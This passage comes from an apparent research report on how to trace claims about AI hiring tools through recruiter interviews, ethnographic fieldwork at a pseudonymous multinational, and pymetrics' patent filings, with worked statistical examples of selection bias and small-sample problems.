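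This is a small example of how a construct is created. If the nonprofit later buys a tool that learns from its files, "leadership" will be one of the columns, and the vendor's engineers may not know that it started as a guess about fraternities. A researcher could ask the recruiter about it today, but in ten years the column might be the only record left.

Recruiters also used the software to find things its makers did not claim it could measure. Eighteen of the 42 said that managers had asked them directly to source by race or gender, and recruiters described searching for terms like "Black Business Student Association" to do it. Others used a graduation year to estimate age, or a profile photograph to judge "polish". Six recruiters kept strictly to the advertised requirements, some because they knew little about the employer, so their consistency may reflect their position more than their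 principles.

### Whose judgement is "fit"?

Fernandez Cruz explains these choices with the work of the sociologist Lauren Rivera, who studied hiring at elite professional service firms. In what Rivera calls cultural matching, employers use a candidate's background, leisure interests and style of self-presentation to judge whether they will like the person and whether the person will fit in. Candidates who resemble existing employees do better. A legal recruiter in Fernandez Cruz's study, for example, said she would not send her best candidate to a conservative law firm if the candidate's LinkedIn profile had a Black Lives Matter banner.

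"Fit" in an employer's records is somebody's judgement of how well a person suits a particular group of colleagues. Tools trained to predict fit learn to predict that judgement. Their scores may still be useful, because people who get on with their colleagues may do better work. But when a vendor says its tool identifies people who fit the job, that is a different claim from saying it identifies people the firm's interviewers would like.

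Performance seems safer as a target, but it has the same problem. Fernandez Cruz cites Rivera's finding that employers also promote workers who are similar to their peers. If a company defines its successful employees as those with promotions or high ratings from managers, the tool's target already contains some cultural matching. The effect on the usual measure of predictive validity can be large. Suppose that similarity to the manager accounts for a share $s$ of the variation in ratings, and has nothing to do with the quality of anyone's work. A tool that detected only similarity would then have this correlation with the ratings:

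$$r = \sqrt{s}$$

With $s = 0.1$, the correlation is about 0.32. That is higher than the 0.2 or so that Barrick and Mount found for conscientiousness, even though the tool's scores would contain no information about how well people work. The 10% is invented, but a validation study that uses managers' ratings as its only outcome can't rule it out.

An employer can reduce the problem by adding outcomes that depend less on a manager's opinion, such as sales or error rates, although a manager may still influence these by giving a favourite the best sales territory. Rivera and András Tilcsik, writing about rating scales in 2019, argued that the tools and metrics of evaluation are "not neutral instruments". Researchers studying a hiring tool should therefore interview the managers who rated the employees in its training data, because those managers' ideas of a good colleague helped shape the tool,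 even if they have never used it.

Rivera studied elite firms, and Fernandez Cruz used the theory to interpret what recruiters said rather than to test it. How much cultural matching affects warehouse hiring is an open question.

### When the recruiter writes the prompt

In all the cases so far, the employer had a product that someone else had designed for a particular purpose. For many recruiters, this is no longer usual. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals between September and December 2025 about generative AI (models that write text). Most used ChatGPT, some used Google's Gemini, and several also used specialised products.

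The researchers asked participants to reconstruct their most recent hire. They then asked what information participants gave the model, what they did with its output, whether they ever deferred to it, and whether they still felt in control of the final decision. The researchers could also request an example prompt, the instruction a user types, from anyone who used a model to evaluate applicants.

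Participants mostly felt that they made the decisions. A director of recruitment said that his team did not use AI for "any, like, real decisions in hiring". He also said that Gemini transcribed the team's conversation with the hiring manager, picked out the themes, and produced the interview questions and the rubric for scoring candidates, which left his team little to do. A recruiter who used an AI agent to screen applicants said she could "almost blindly" forward the 15% it approved, but still felt in control because the bot did only what she told it. Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring because it shapes the criteria and summaries that people then use to decide.

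This changes what a researcher has to look for. With a product like pymetrics, the vendor and its client settle the data, the target and the construct before the first applicant arrives. A junior recruiter in the study instead asked ChatGPT for the percentage match between a résumé and a job description. She chose the data and, through her prompt, the construct, "match". Nobody chose a target, since the model had no information about how anyone performed at that company. She called the answer "a helpful tip". It looks like a score from a hiring tool, but the percentage doesn't correspond to any outcome that anyone could check.

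OpenAI did not write that prompt, so it can't explain the assumption in it. The recruiter can explain only part of the assumption, because she chose the word "match" but the model's training determined whether six years of experience counts for more than a degree. A researcher tracing the claim needs both parts, and the recruiter's part exists only in what she typed.

| Record to collect | What a researcher can learn from it | Main weakness |
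|---|---|---|
| The prompt and any saved template | Which qualities the recruiter asked about, and in what words | It may sit in a personal account that the employer can't see |
| Every draft of the rubric | Which criteria the model proposed and which a person added or removed | Many teams keep only the final version |
| The notes or transcript that went into the model | Whether the hiring manager ever mentioned a criterion | The manager may have raised it in another conversation |
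| The model's name, version and date | Which model produced the text | The company that runs it may have withdrawn that version |
| The log of outputs, with the decision on each candidate | Whether people followed the output | It doesn't contain their reasons |

One incident from the study shows how these records would be used together. The same director of recruitment found that his team had used an AI-written rubric without reviewing it. Item seven did not belong there, nobody had asked the candidates about it, and it had distorted the rankings. The interview shows that this happened, but not where item seven came from. A researcher with the transcript could check whether the hiring manager had mentioned it. If not, the researcher could run the same prompt twenty times, and then again with transcripts about other jobs. An item that keeps appearing whatever the manager said must come from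 the model.

If a recruiter used a general model such as ChatGPT to write a rubric, researchers couldn't trace its criteria to their sources. The model's training text probably includes thousands of published rubrics and interview guides, and nobody can tell which of them produced a particular item. Recruiters copied criteria from books and old files long before ChatGPT, so borrowed assumptions aren't new. But a historian could look for the original of a copied rubric, whereas a model writes a new one for each job.

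*Beyond the Resumé* (Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) gives rubrics an even larger role. In its system, a language model interviews the applicant and keeps updating its estimates of the traits listed in a rubric. The researchers tested it on simulated applicants with assigned levels of ability, and the estimates moved towards those levels. This is a fair test of whether the system can recover a trait that exists, but a real applicant may have no fixed level of "ownership" or whatever else an employer writes in the rubric. The claim that the listed traits exist and matter for the job comes from whoever wrote the rubric, which may now be another language model.

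Because applicants use the same models, several participants in Surati and colleagues' study had become suspicious of applications that matched the job description too well. One treated words in bold type as a "yellow flag". A program that scores the match between a résumé and a posting would give its highest scores to the applications these recruiters trust least. Some said they now relied more on gut instinct and their sense of a company's culture, which brings back the judgements Rivera described.

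Surati and colleagues contacted 560 people on LinkedIn and interviewed 19 of them, then recruited three more participants through acquaintances and referrals. All had to report using generative AI in hiring, so the study can't show how many recruiters do. Participants described their prompts from memory, and three withheld details because of company policy, so there is good reason to ask for the prompts themselves.

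### Can talk stand in for conduct?

Every study in this section relies on what people told an interviewer. Jerolmack and Khan (2014), in *Talk Is Cheap*, argue that sociologists trust such accounts too much. They use the term "attitudinal fallacy" for the mistake of inferring what people do in a situation from what they say about it.

Their oldest example is from the 1930s, when Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. The three made 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, and only one business refused to serve them. Six months later LaPiere asked the same businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, and only one said yes.

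According to Jerolmack and Khan, employers' survey answers in a hiring study by Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian implied a 61.7% chance of a callback for a Black man with a criminal record, but when such men applied for jobs, 14.7% got one. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since an employer may be willing to hire a person and still call someone else first. A further result, that employers' answers did not predict their own behaviour, is disputed. *Do Employers "Walk the Talk" After All*, a methods paper, uses the study as its example of an underpowered design, one with too few cases to detect a real effect reliably. Even if employers who sounded more willing did call back somewhat more often, the survey would still have been a bad guide to the number of callbacks.

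This can happen without anyone lying. Jerolmack and Khan describe factory workers who exaggerated how often they went to union meetings. The researcher who had observed them thought they were answering a different question, such as how often they pictured themselves going. A recruiter asked "How often do you overrule the ranking?" may likewise say how often a careful recruiter should.

Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, reply that the match between attitudes and behaviour is too narrow a test of interviews. Researchers can also use interviews to learn how people classify each other, what they imagine and whom they want to be, much of which an observer can't see. An observer may also miss facts that explain what someone does, such as family obligations or a prison record. Interviewers can choose whom to compare, as Swidler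 did with Americans who had stayed married or divorced, whereas ethnographers have to work with whoever is at the site. Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, sums up another part of the reply, that talk is itself a kind of action.

Lamont and Swidler concede that interviews encourage people to tell a more coherent story than they lived, draw attention to individuals and away from institutions, and have little historical depth. Jerolmack and Khan accept that interviews are useful for learning how people see things and for reconstructing past events, and they note that what people say about voting is a good guide to how they vote. But they want researchers who infer what people do from what they say to produce evidence that the two match in that case.

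The two sides are closer than the titles suggest, and for tracing a claim, their disagreement mostly depends on which question the researcher is asking. An interview is the natural way to learn what a recruiter takes "strong match" to mean. A vendor's definition is no substitute, and neither is a log, since two recruiters may reject the same candidate for opposite reasons. How often the recruiter rejects strong matches is a question about conduct, so Jerolmack and Khan's warning applies in full, and Fernandez Cruz admits that interviews can't fully separate what recruiters say they do from what they do at work.

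Recruiters in the 2026 study thought that AI should not make hiring decisions, so they had a reason to play down their reliance on it. An admission of relying on it "almost blindly" is therefore good evidence that the practice exists, but it doesn't show how common the practice is.

### Checking an answer against a file

Interviews about a hiring tool work best when they start from a real vacancy. The recruiter opens the file of the last job they filled, and the researcher asks about candidates one at a time. What did you learn from this score? Did you look at anyone below this line? Why did this person advance despite a low score? The researcher should ask the recruiter to explain the score before showing them the vendor's definition.

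The researcher can then compare the answers with the records in the applicant tracking system, the database where the employer keeps its applications. Suppose a recruiter says she often overrules the tool's ranking, but the records show that it recommended 40 of 200 applicants and that she advanced 38 of those and two others. She departed from the tool in four of 200 cases, or 2%. She may still be sincere, because she probably thought hardest about those four and remembers them best.

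Studies of hiring tools have interviewed too few hiring managers. Li and colleagues' 15 participants were recruiters and HR staff, and the other two samples were almost entirely recruiters. Pager used 55 in-depth interviews with hiring managers to study how employers form their views of different groups, but did not study hiring tools. Most of what the studies of tools report about managers is second-hand, such as the wealth management recruiter's interpretation of a hint. The manager might explain the same hint differently, or deny having given it.

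Some of recruiters' habits won't show up in either interviews or records. A recruiter who never scrolls past the first page of results may not think of this as a decision, so she won't mention it, and the system may not record it. A researcher would have to sit next to her as she works to notice it.

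## Observing a hiring tool being built and used

Ethnographers sit next to people as they work, often for months. They also go to meetings, where they hear decisions that nobody writes down. If a recruiter advances a candidate who is one point short of the cut-off, the applicant tracking system will record that she advanced, but probably not the remark that led to this.

An ethnographer can also hear the same claim from different groups. A vendor, a client's data scientists and its recruiters may all say that a tool finds the best people, while the vendor is thinking about bias, the data scientists about how closely applicants resemble current staff, and the recruiters about how many applications they still have to read.

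### Anthropologists among programmers

This kind of research is older than today's hiring tools. In the 1980s many AI researchers built expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from human specialists. The people who interviewed the specialists and wrote the rules called themselves knowledge engineers, and the anthropologist Diana Forsythe did years of fieldwork among them. She found that they tended to treat knowledge as something a specialist carries in their head and can state as rules. They tended to leave out what the specialist knew only through practice or worked out with colleagues, and they did not think of this as a choice they had made. A modern vendor may skip the interviews and measure a company's best employees instead, but somebody still has to choose those employees.

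*The ethnographer and the algorithm* (Christin, 2020) explains why fieldwork suits software that outsiders can't inspect. Companies keep their code secret, and most people couldn't read it anyway. Machine learning produces models that even programmers can't follow, and some systems are too large for anyone to know which part is responsible for a decision. Christin therefore recommends studying what people do around the software. In one approach, which she calls "algorithmic refraction", the researcher looks for what changes when a tool enters a workplace that already has its own habits and rivalries. In her fieldwork in American and French newsrooms, some journalists dismissed click counts as "vanity metrics", while others welcomed them as democratic feedback. She also recommends comparing workplaces. She and Sarah Brayne found that police departments applied predictive software more strictly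 than criminal courts did, partly because the police are more hierarchical.

Christin builds on the anthropologist Nick Seaver, who recommends "scavenging", or collecting evidence wherever it turns up, including in press releases, off-the-record chats and the hallways of industry conferences. Seaver also criticises audits that look only at inputs and outputs, because they help make the software look like a sealed box. A researcher whom no company will admit can fall back on scavenging. Christin concedes that few ethnographers have concentrated on algorithms because they can study only the places they have access to.

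### Seven months at MultiCo

The most detailed fieldwork on a hiring tool is in *Hiring Algorithms* (2019), by Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman of VU Amsterdam. They studied a consumer goods multinational, which they call MultiCo, with almost 200,000 employees and annual revenue of more than $50 billion. Every year more than 10,000 people apply for about 100 places on its European trainee programmes. In 2018 MultiCo replaced its online tests, such as a test of logical reasoning, with computer games from a vendor the researchers call NeuroYou, and added recorded video interviews.

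Between October 2018 and April 2019 the researchers observed the work for 726 hours, about 24 hours a week, without taking part in it. They sat in on 110 meetings and 27 selection events, where managers assess candidates in person. They also held 32 formal and 18 informal interviews with candidates, the human resources (HR) team, NeuroYou employees and MultiCo's own AI team, made up of several data scientists and a "People Analytics" manager.

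MultiCo ran its pilot of the tool in autumn 2017, a year before the observations began. The researchers watched people use, analyse and adjust the tool, but they had to reconstruct its first version from documents, interviews and what staff later said about it. Their evidence on the pilot relies partly on memory, which can be unreliable, and some of it comes from HR managers retelling the story to an audience they wanted to persuade.

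### How forty people became a profile

For the pilot, HR managers asked 40 top-performing employees and more than 350 candidates for the trainee programmes to play the games and record answers to questions on video. The games were meant to measure cognitive, social and emotional qualities, such as the ability to switch between tasks, assertiveness and skill at recognising expressions. The software extracted data on speech, intonation and facial expressions from the videos. NeuroYou said it could assess over 150 skills and traits.

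The AI team then built an algorithm that extracted the traits of the top performers and gave each applicant a percentage score for how well they matched. A score of 95 supposedly meant that the applicant matched 95% of the top-performer profile, and people at MultiCo read it as a prediction that the applicant would do well.

Matching the profile doesn't necessarily mean doing the job well, because the profile depends on several choices. HR chose the 40 by their appraisal scores, which at most companies are largely managers' opinions. If MultiCo's appraisals reward people who resemble their managers, as Rivera found at elite firms, the profile will reflect some of that resemblance. The researchers also mention no group of weak performers in the pilot. Without one, nobody can tell how good a score of 95 is, because MultiCo's worst employees might score 90.

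Forty people are also few for a comparison on 150 traits. Suppose that the top performers were no different from anyone else, and that the AI team tested each trait at the usual 5% significance level. On average, this many traits would still look distinctive by chance:

$$150 \times 0.05 = 7.5$$

Van den Broek and colleagues don't report whether the AI team allowed for this. An ethnographer who was there could have asked, which is a good reason to arrive before the pilot.

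### Did the pilot expose biased assessors?

The finding that HR repeated most often was that MultiCo's assessors tended to choose more extraverted candidates, while the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. HR managers took this as a sign of bias and concluded that "we are not always assessing candidates on what actually makes them successful". They described the result at every group panel, the final round in which senior managers choose whom to hire. The senior managers were impressed, and some wanted to play the games themselves.

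The pilot is weaker evidence than the managers thought, though HR may have been right. The gap may be due to chance. The average of 40 people has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{40} \approx 0.16$ standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely explanation only if the top performers were at least about 0.3 standard deviations below the average. The researchers don't give the size of the gap.

It is also unclear whom HR was comparing. Van den Broek and colleagues describe a gap between top performers and the average employee in one place, and between top performers and candidates in another. The pilot tested only candidates and top performers, so any figure for the average employee must have come from elsewhere. If the comparison was with candidates, there is an innocent explanation for the gap, because people who want a job have more reason to be lively on video than employees who are doing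 HR a favour. The 40 employees may also have had different jobs from those the candidates were applying for, and an outgoing manner may be more useful on a sales programme than in accounts.

Even a real gap between top performers and other employees can mislead, because the company's hiring process selected all of them. Suppose 400 people apply, half of them outgoing and half skilled, with no connection between the two traits. Assessors hire anyone who is outgoing or skilled, and only skill affects how well people work. All 100 of the unskilled employees are then outgoing, compared with 100 of the 200 skilled ones, so being outgoing appears to hurt performance even though it has no effect.

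| Applicants | Number | Hired | Perform well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing and skilled | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Outgoing, not skilled | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Quiet and skilled | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Quiet, not skilled | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 300 people hired, 200 (67%) are outgoing. Of the 200 who perform well, 100 (50%) are outgoing. So good performers are less likely to be outgoing than employees overall, even though being quiet doesn't help anyone do the job.

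In this example, HR would be right about the assessors, who hired 100 people for a quality that made no difference. But a tool that treated quietness as a mark of success would also be wrong, because quiet applicants are no more skilled than outgoing ones. A comparison with all 400 applicants would have shown this, as half of them are outgoing too. The researchers don't report whether low extraversion became part of MultiCo's profile. If it did, the company may have replaced an irrelevant preference for outgoing applicants with an equally irrelevant preference for quiet ones.

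HR could have tested its reading by comparing trainees who had received equal marks from the assessors. If the outgoing ones later did worse than the quiet ones, the assessors had been giving too many marks for extraversion. This comparison works even though it includes only people who were hired, because it holds constant the marks on which hiring depended. It would have taken a year or two, and HR had already settled on its reading.

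The HR team had been looking for bias long before the pilot. It removed résumés from selection events, trained managers to notice their prejudices, and challenged anyone who rejected a candidate for "lack of culture fit". Managers joked about the "bias police". In spring 2017 HR began to look for technology to help. Almost any disagreement between the assessors and the games would have seemed to confirm that the technology was needed. The evidence against the assessors also came from the product that NeuroYou wanted to sell.

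### One score with several meanings

People at MultiCo made quite different claims about the tool once it was in use. Van den Broek and colleagues organize their account around fairness, but their field notes also make it possible to follow these claims from one group to the next.

| Who made the claim | What they said | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroYou, in company documents | The product would "eliminate bias and guarantee objective and role-specific evaluations" | Scores reflect only what matters for each role |
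| AI team | The score is the match with MultiCo's top performers | The 40 share traits that set them apart from other employees |
| HR, to managers | The tool is "more or less a proxy for diversity of thought" | Choosing people who match a profile brings in people who think differently |
| HR, to candidates | The games are "impossible to fake" | Practice and help from friends don't raise a score |
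| HR, among themselves | The same cut-off gives everyone the same treatment | The cut-off stays the same |
| Some managers | The tool risks "cloning people" | High scorers resemble each other in ways that affect their work |

HR's claim about diversity is hard to reconcile with the AI team's match score, which rewards similarity by design. The tool could still produce a more diverse intake if the old assessors had chosen an even narrower range of people. The managers who worried about cloning understood the calculation better than the people who explained it to them. It seems unlikely that anyone was lying. HR was responsible for fairness and diversity, and described the product in those terms.

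Senior managers also received a "word cloud" of each candidate's dominant traits, based on the scores, and an HR manager helped them write questions about it. For the trait "emotionality", a manager could ask whether the candidate's emotions had ever got in the way. Nearly everyone can think of such a time, so the answer will usually seem to confirm the score, even if the game didn't measure emotionality. Vendor documents would not mention this use of the product, and a manager asked about it a year later might remember only that the candidate had seemed emotional.

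### The cut-off moves

MultiCo kept people involved at every step. Members of the HR team rejected applicants based on their game scores, and no rejection was automatic. HR decided that the algorithm's recommendations on the videos were not yet reliable, so its own staff marked the answers on a standard form. Applicants then had a day of role-plays and interviews with junior managers, followed by the group panel. A customer list that named MultiCo as a user of NeuroYou's video analysis would therefore have been misleading. However, someone on the HR team later mentioned a cut-off of 86% for the video interviews. This may refer to marks on the form, or the team may have gone back to using the algorithm's scores.

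The AI team had calculated one fixed cut-off from the pilot, and HR adopted it to treat all candidates the same, but did not keep to it. The German management programme had so many applicants that, as one HR professional put it, "we can really hand-pick every single candidate", and HR set the cut-off there at 85% or more. For the supply programme in Britain, they could not "be so picky". They also made exceptions for individuals because of a language or a degree, or out of sympathy. One of them said, "If it's one percent difference, you can just move her forward".

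The entry-level manager interviewed by Li and colleagues adjusted the cut-off to the number of applicants, which is defensible if the score only ranks people. But HR had told people that the fixed cut-off was part of what made the process fair. The HR manager saw the problem and asked the AI team for a separate cut-off for each programme, fixed for the whole recruitment cycle.

An auditor who later calculated selection rates using the official cut-off would be describing a process that HR had stopped following. To calculate them correctly, the auditor would need the actual cut-off for each programme and week, plus a list of the people HR had let through below it. The weekly meeting may be the only place where anyone stated all of this.

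### The intern and the second account

Several candidates told HR that they didn't recognise themselves in their results, and one asked the company to delete his data, which it did. Others took the games again. One candidate for the leadership programme, who had a very low match score, opened a second account under another email address and scored high. HR rejected him for having an unfair advantage.

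HR treated this as a case of cheating, but it is also evidence about the test. Low scores tend to rise towards the average when people repeat a test, so some improvement is normal. Suppose that the games are fairly reliable, with a correlation of 0.7 between one attempt and the next, and that the candidate first scored two standard deviations below the average. His expected second score would be 1.4 standard deviations below the average, with a spread of about 0.71, so he would have about a 1 in 40 chance of reaching the average. These numbers are invented, and the researchers don't report how many people took the games twice. Still, a jump from "really low" to high suggests that practice or another person helped, or that the games are less reliable than I assumed. One candidate told the researchers that two people could beat a memory game by photographing the figures.

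HR could have learned from the duplicate accounts, since each was an accidental retest. If most repeat players had improved sharply, that would have cast doubt on the claim that the games were impossible to fake and on the assumption that a score reflects a lasting trait.

Another dispute involved a different kind of evidence, a manager's experience of working with a candidate. A sales manager wanted to hire his current intern, who had already done well in the job but had scored 30%. The manager argued that "our human assessment should be leading", but HR refused to make an exception, saying it had to treat everyone the same way. The intern was more relaxed than his boss. He took the score to mean that he could not concentrate, and said this was "kind of true".

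The manager had watched the intern do the work, which is usually better evidence than a game. He may also have liked the intern, and companies want a common standard partly to stop managers from exempting their favourites. HR's reply is a good argument for applying one rule to everybody, but it doesn't show whether 30% was an accurate assessment of this intern. The original claim was that the tool was both accurate and consistent, and each side was defending one part of it.

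Some managers adapted without arguing and began to look for qualities they thought the games did not measure. One said he assessed whether people took the lead, "but also if they let others speak", because he feared the company would end up with only leaders. The human assessment had changed in response to the tool, so it was no longer an independent check on the tool.

### When nobody hired the top scorers

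Several months after the launch, the AI team discovered that HR had not been using the algorithm as intended. Recruiters had started using it at different times, one had used the wrong algorithm for an extra week, and one group of candidates had passed to the next step without any filtering. The People Analytics manager was unhappy because she had wanted to compare candidates from before and after the algorithm's introduction and now considered her data contaminated.

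The unfiltered group was the most useful evidence MultiCo had. Employers rarely learn more about the people they screen out, but here some candidates whom the algorithm would have excluded met assessors. One of them, whom the researchers call Alex, had scored 83 on the games and was the only candidate to receive an offer for the sales programme in Spain. He turned it down. An HR professional pointed out that the team would have rejected him under the current rules, and decided that success was "unpredictable". One case can't show that success is unpredictable, but if the AI team had compared the whole unfiltered group with the others, it would have had the beginnings of a real test.

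The doubts led to open disagreement at a meeting in spring 2019. The People Analytics manager presented results in which human assessors had rejected candidates with match scores of 92%. The HR manager asked whether the AI assessment worked. The reply was, "You mean, does the human assessment work?" The HR manager said either could be failing, and "they are clearly not matching".

She was right that the figures could not show which side had failed, and they don't even show that either had. MultiCo had about 100 places, so it had to reject some high scorers. The later rounds were also supposed to assess something else, such as social skills, so there would have been little point in them if they only repeated the games.

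There is a statistical reason to expect disagreement as well. The assessors met only people with high scores, and differences within a narrow range predict less than differences across the whole range. Suppose that among all applicants the match score had a correlation of 0.4 with the assessors' judgement. If only the top tenth went through, the spread of their scores would be about 0.41 of the original spread, and the correlation among them would be:

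$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.41}{\sqrt{1 - 0.4^2 + 0.4^2 \times 0.41^2}} \approx 0.18$$

A correlation of 0.18 would be hard to see in a meeting, and some people with 92% would certainly fail.

The People Analytics manager's question also casts doubt on her own tool. If managers are too biased to trust at a selection event, it is not obvious why their appraisals should be good enough to identify the 40 top performers. In 2017 HR took a mismatch between the assessors and the games as proof that the assessors were biased, but in 2019 an HR manager saw a similar mismatch and wondered whether the games were at fault. To tell whether the assessors or the games were wrong, MultiCo needed to know how the people it hired had performed, measured where possible by something other than a manager's opinion.

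### Developers who wanted the experts out

MultiCo's HR staff encountered a tool that was already running, whereas *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (2021) concentrates on the people who built one. The three researchers spent two years following the development of a machine learning system for hiring at a large international organisation. The developers set out to get the hiring experts "out the loop" because they believed an algorithm could find the truth in the data without them.

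The developers needed knowledge that was independent of the experts, or the system would only repeat what recruiters already believed. But the system also had to be useful to those recruiters. The developers moved back and forth between leaving the experts' knowledge out and letting it in, and ended with a practice that combined the two. The researchers call this process mutual learning, because working closely with the technology made both developers and experts think about how they knew what they knew.

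A vendor may say that its system learned from data, and the developers may have intended that at first. But if recruiters later advised on which data to use or which results made sense, some of the system's assumptions came from them. Inspecting the finished model would not show which assumptions came from the recruiters and which from the data. To trace the claim, a researcher would need the intermediate versions, or would need to have been present when the developers changed their minds.

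Forsythe's knowledge engineers wanted the experts' knowledge and thought they could extract it, while the developers in the 2021 study hoped to do without it. *Who and What Drives Algorithm Development*, an ethnographic study of an AI start-up, describes an approach between these two. The company hired radiologists to label images, and its chief executive summed up the method as "annotate and build". The staff treated the radiologists' expertise as necessary to the algorithm but not central. People who label recorded answers for a hiring tool are in a similar position.

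VU Amsterdam's *Collaborative AI* turns this work into advice, recommending that developers involve experts and decision makers from the start. It gives the example of a complex algorithm for matching candidates that failed because it did not fit the way recruiters worked, while a simpler tool that pointed out overlooked candidates succeeded. Success here seems to mean that recruiters found the tool useful, but a tool that fits their work can still recommend the wrong people.

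Van den Broek's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence at Work* (2022), draws on three years with a vendor and its main client. She divides the effort behind a hiring algorithm into data work, knowledge work and values work. MultiCo offers an example of each, though applying these labels to the 2019 study is this report's interpretation. Persuading 40 busy people to play computer games was data work. The argument over extraversion was knowledge work because it was about what makes an employee successful, and the argument over whether to bend the cut-off was values work. The division is useful for planning fieldwork, since a researcher who attends only the data scientists' meetings will miss most of the values work.

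The 2019 paper leaves the quarrels unresolved and presents its findings as preliminary. A later paper by the same researchers, *Is There Fairness in AI?* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2025), describes how such a conflict ended. HR's version of fairness crowded out the versions that other experts practised. HR's professional duty to keep hiring fair justified the AI procedures, which gave HR a way to fulfil that duty and strengthened its claim to be in charge of fairness. This helps to explain why a claim can survive evidence against it, because a manager who said that the tool was inaccurate found that he was also accusing HR of being unfair.

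HR did respond to hiring managers' objections, however. Van den Broek (2023) reported in *AI and fairness*, a talk in Sweden, that the department redesigned the technology but kept its automated selection decisions. She found this surprising, since the department could have used the tool only to advise people. The redesign may have improved the predictions or only reduced the complaints. A researcher would have to look at how the new hires performed to find out which.

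### What fieldwork at one company can support

MultiCo had a hundred applicants for every place and its own data scientists. A chain of shops that buys a ready-made test has nobody in the People Analytics manager's position, so the argument over the 92% scores could not happen there. In *AI Reshaping Work Practices*, a set of lecture slides, Huysman (2025) says that a typology of AI at work isn't possible because the effects differ in every context. Her group therefore collects many cases and compares them.

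A single case can disprove a general claim. MultiCo had a human decision at every step, yet people there rejected candidates on scores they later doubted. Anyone who argues that human oversight is enough to catch a faulty tool has to account for that. The case can't show how often this happens elsewhere.

The papers, the talk and the thesis all describe a large international company, or a vendor and its client, that introduced AI into hiring. They probably share much of their fieldwork, so they are better treated as one body of evidence examined from several angles than as independent confirmations.

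Fieldwork requires permission from the company, and many vendors refuse even an interview. Huysman calls collaboration with organisations the lifeblood of the research. A company that lets observers into its meetings for seven months is probably more confident about its hiring, or more curious about it, than most. Permission also has limits. For the 2019 paper, the researchers observed MultiCo's staff at length but relied on interviews and documents for much of what they learned about NeuroYou. They can therefore describe what happened to the match score in Germany and Britain after the sale, but not which laboratory tasks the games came from or who picked them.

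The observers are another source of variation. Christin points out that two ethnographers with the same question will not get the same data, since people will speak differently to a young woman from a university and to a retired personnel director. She mentions an exercise proposed by the sociologist Mitchell Duneier, in which researchers imagine how the people who refused to talk to them would react to the finished work. For MultiCo, the researchers could imagine a NeuroYou engineer saying that they had recorded every doubt about the games but had not tested them. That would be a fair description of the method. An ethnographer can establish that HR lost confidence in a score, but a validation study is needed to determine whether HR was right.

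Software also changes faster than research is published. The observations for the 2019 paper ended in April of that year, but the fuller article on fairness didn't appear until 2025. The department in van den Broek's talk redesigned its tool, so an account of the early version can't be used to judge the later one. Fieldworkers can reduce this problem by recording the software version, the cut-off and the date with each observation. Users may not know which version they are running, as with the recruiter who ran the wrong algorithm for a week.

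The pseudonyms are the most serious obstacle to tracing a claim, as they were in the Italian interviews with vendors. If someone published a good validation study of the real product, readers of the MultiCo papers could not connect it to the tool they had read about. But the pseudonyms are also part of the reason the evidence exists. An HR manager who expected to see her company's name in print might not have asked, in front of an observer, whether the tool worked.

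Research at named companies has a different weakness. In a paper announced by the research group NERDS, Mesut Kaya and Toine Bogers describe the development and use of a system that recommends candidates to recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish job portal. Because the company is named, readers can compare the paper with other work on the same system, but the account comes from people who helped to build it.

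Researchers could get some of the benefit of both arrangements by depositing the real names, product versions and vendor's documents with an archive that keeps them closed for an agreed period, perhaps until the vendor withdraws the product. Companies already accept that historians may read their old personnel files decades later, and a vendor might accept the same terms for a game it no longer sells.

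## Combining the methods on one product: the pymetrics games

The studies of MultiCo's tool use pseudonyms, so readers can't connect them with anything else written on the same product. The vendor pymetrics is easier to follow because it has let people write about it under its own name. It filed for patents, opened its code to computer scientists in 2020, and later gave another team its records of about four million applications. The main kind of evidence still missing seems to be fieldwork inside the company.

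Pymetrics has applicants play computer games, and a program compares their play with that of people who already do the job. The company claims that the applicants who play most like the employer's best people are the most likely to succeed. This assumes that the games measure something lasting about a person, and that whatever sets the chosen employees apart also matters for the work.

### The patent filing

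Polli and Yoo (2019) described the method in a US patent application, *Systems and methods for data-driven identification of talent*. Frida Polli, a neuroscientist, co-founded pymetrics. The Canadian version, which has the same title, claims a priority date of June 2014. It describes a process in which a firm's employees play the games and the firm supplies ratings of their work. A program learns which patterns of play go with high ratings. Applicants then play the same games and get a "fit score" from 0 to 100%.

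One example is a consulting firm with 22 employees, four of whom the firm had named as top performers. The model identified all four but wrongly added two others, so it classified 20 of the 22 employees (91%) correctly. A program that called nobody a top performer would have classified 18 (82%) correctly. The inventors don't mention testing the model on a separate group of employees. By 2020 pymetrics was taking 64 measurements from each player. With that many measurements and only 22 people, a simple linear rule could almost always separate any four employees from the rest, even four chosen at random.

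A better test came when 235 students applied to the same firm. Its own résumé review picked 94 for interview, and eight of them got offers (8.5%). The model picked 28, and five got offers (17.9%). The difference is in the right direction, but the numbers are small. The significance test that Bommasani and colleagues use for selection rates gives:

$$\frac{0.179 - 0.085}{0.066} \approx 1.4$$

The test statistic is below the usual threshold of 1.96, even if no student was in both groups. A job offer also reflects an interviewer's opinion, and the example has no data on the students once they started work. In another example, the aim was to find summer associates who would stay in consulting. Within one filing, "success" meant a good rating, a job offer or a career in the same industry.

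*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a 2021 paper by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, including four pymetrics employees, gives the best description of the product that customers bought. The earlier consulting example compared a firm's top performers with its other employees, but the 2020 product compared them with other players chosen to resemble likely applicants, so the firm's weaker employees might score just as high. Neither document explains the change, so it would be a good subject for an interview.

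### From laboratory task to game

The filing lists 17 laboratory tasks, and a table of test results gives 16 of them a simpler name in brackets. The Tower of London becomes "Towers" and the Balloon Analogue Risk Task becomes "Balloons". This is strong evidence that the games derive from the laboratory tasks, because the makers themselves recorded which task each game came from.

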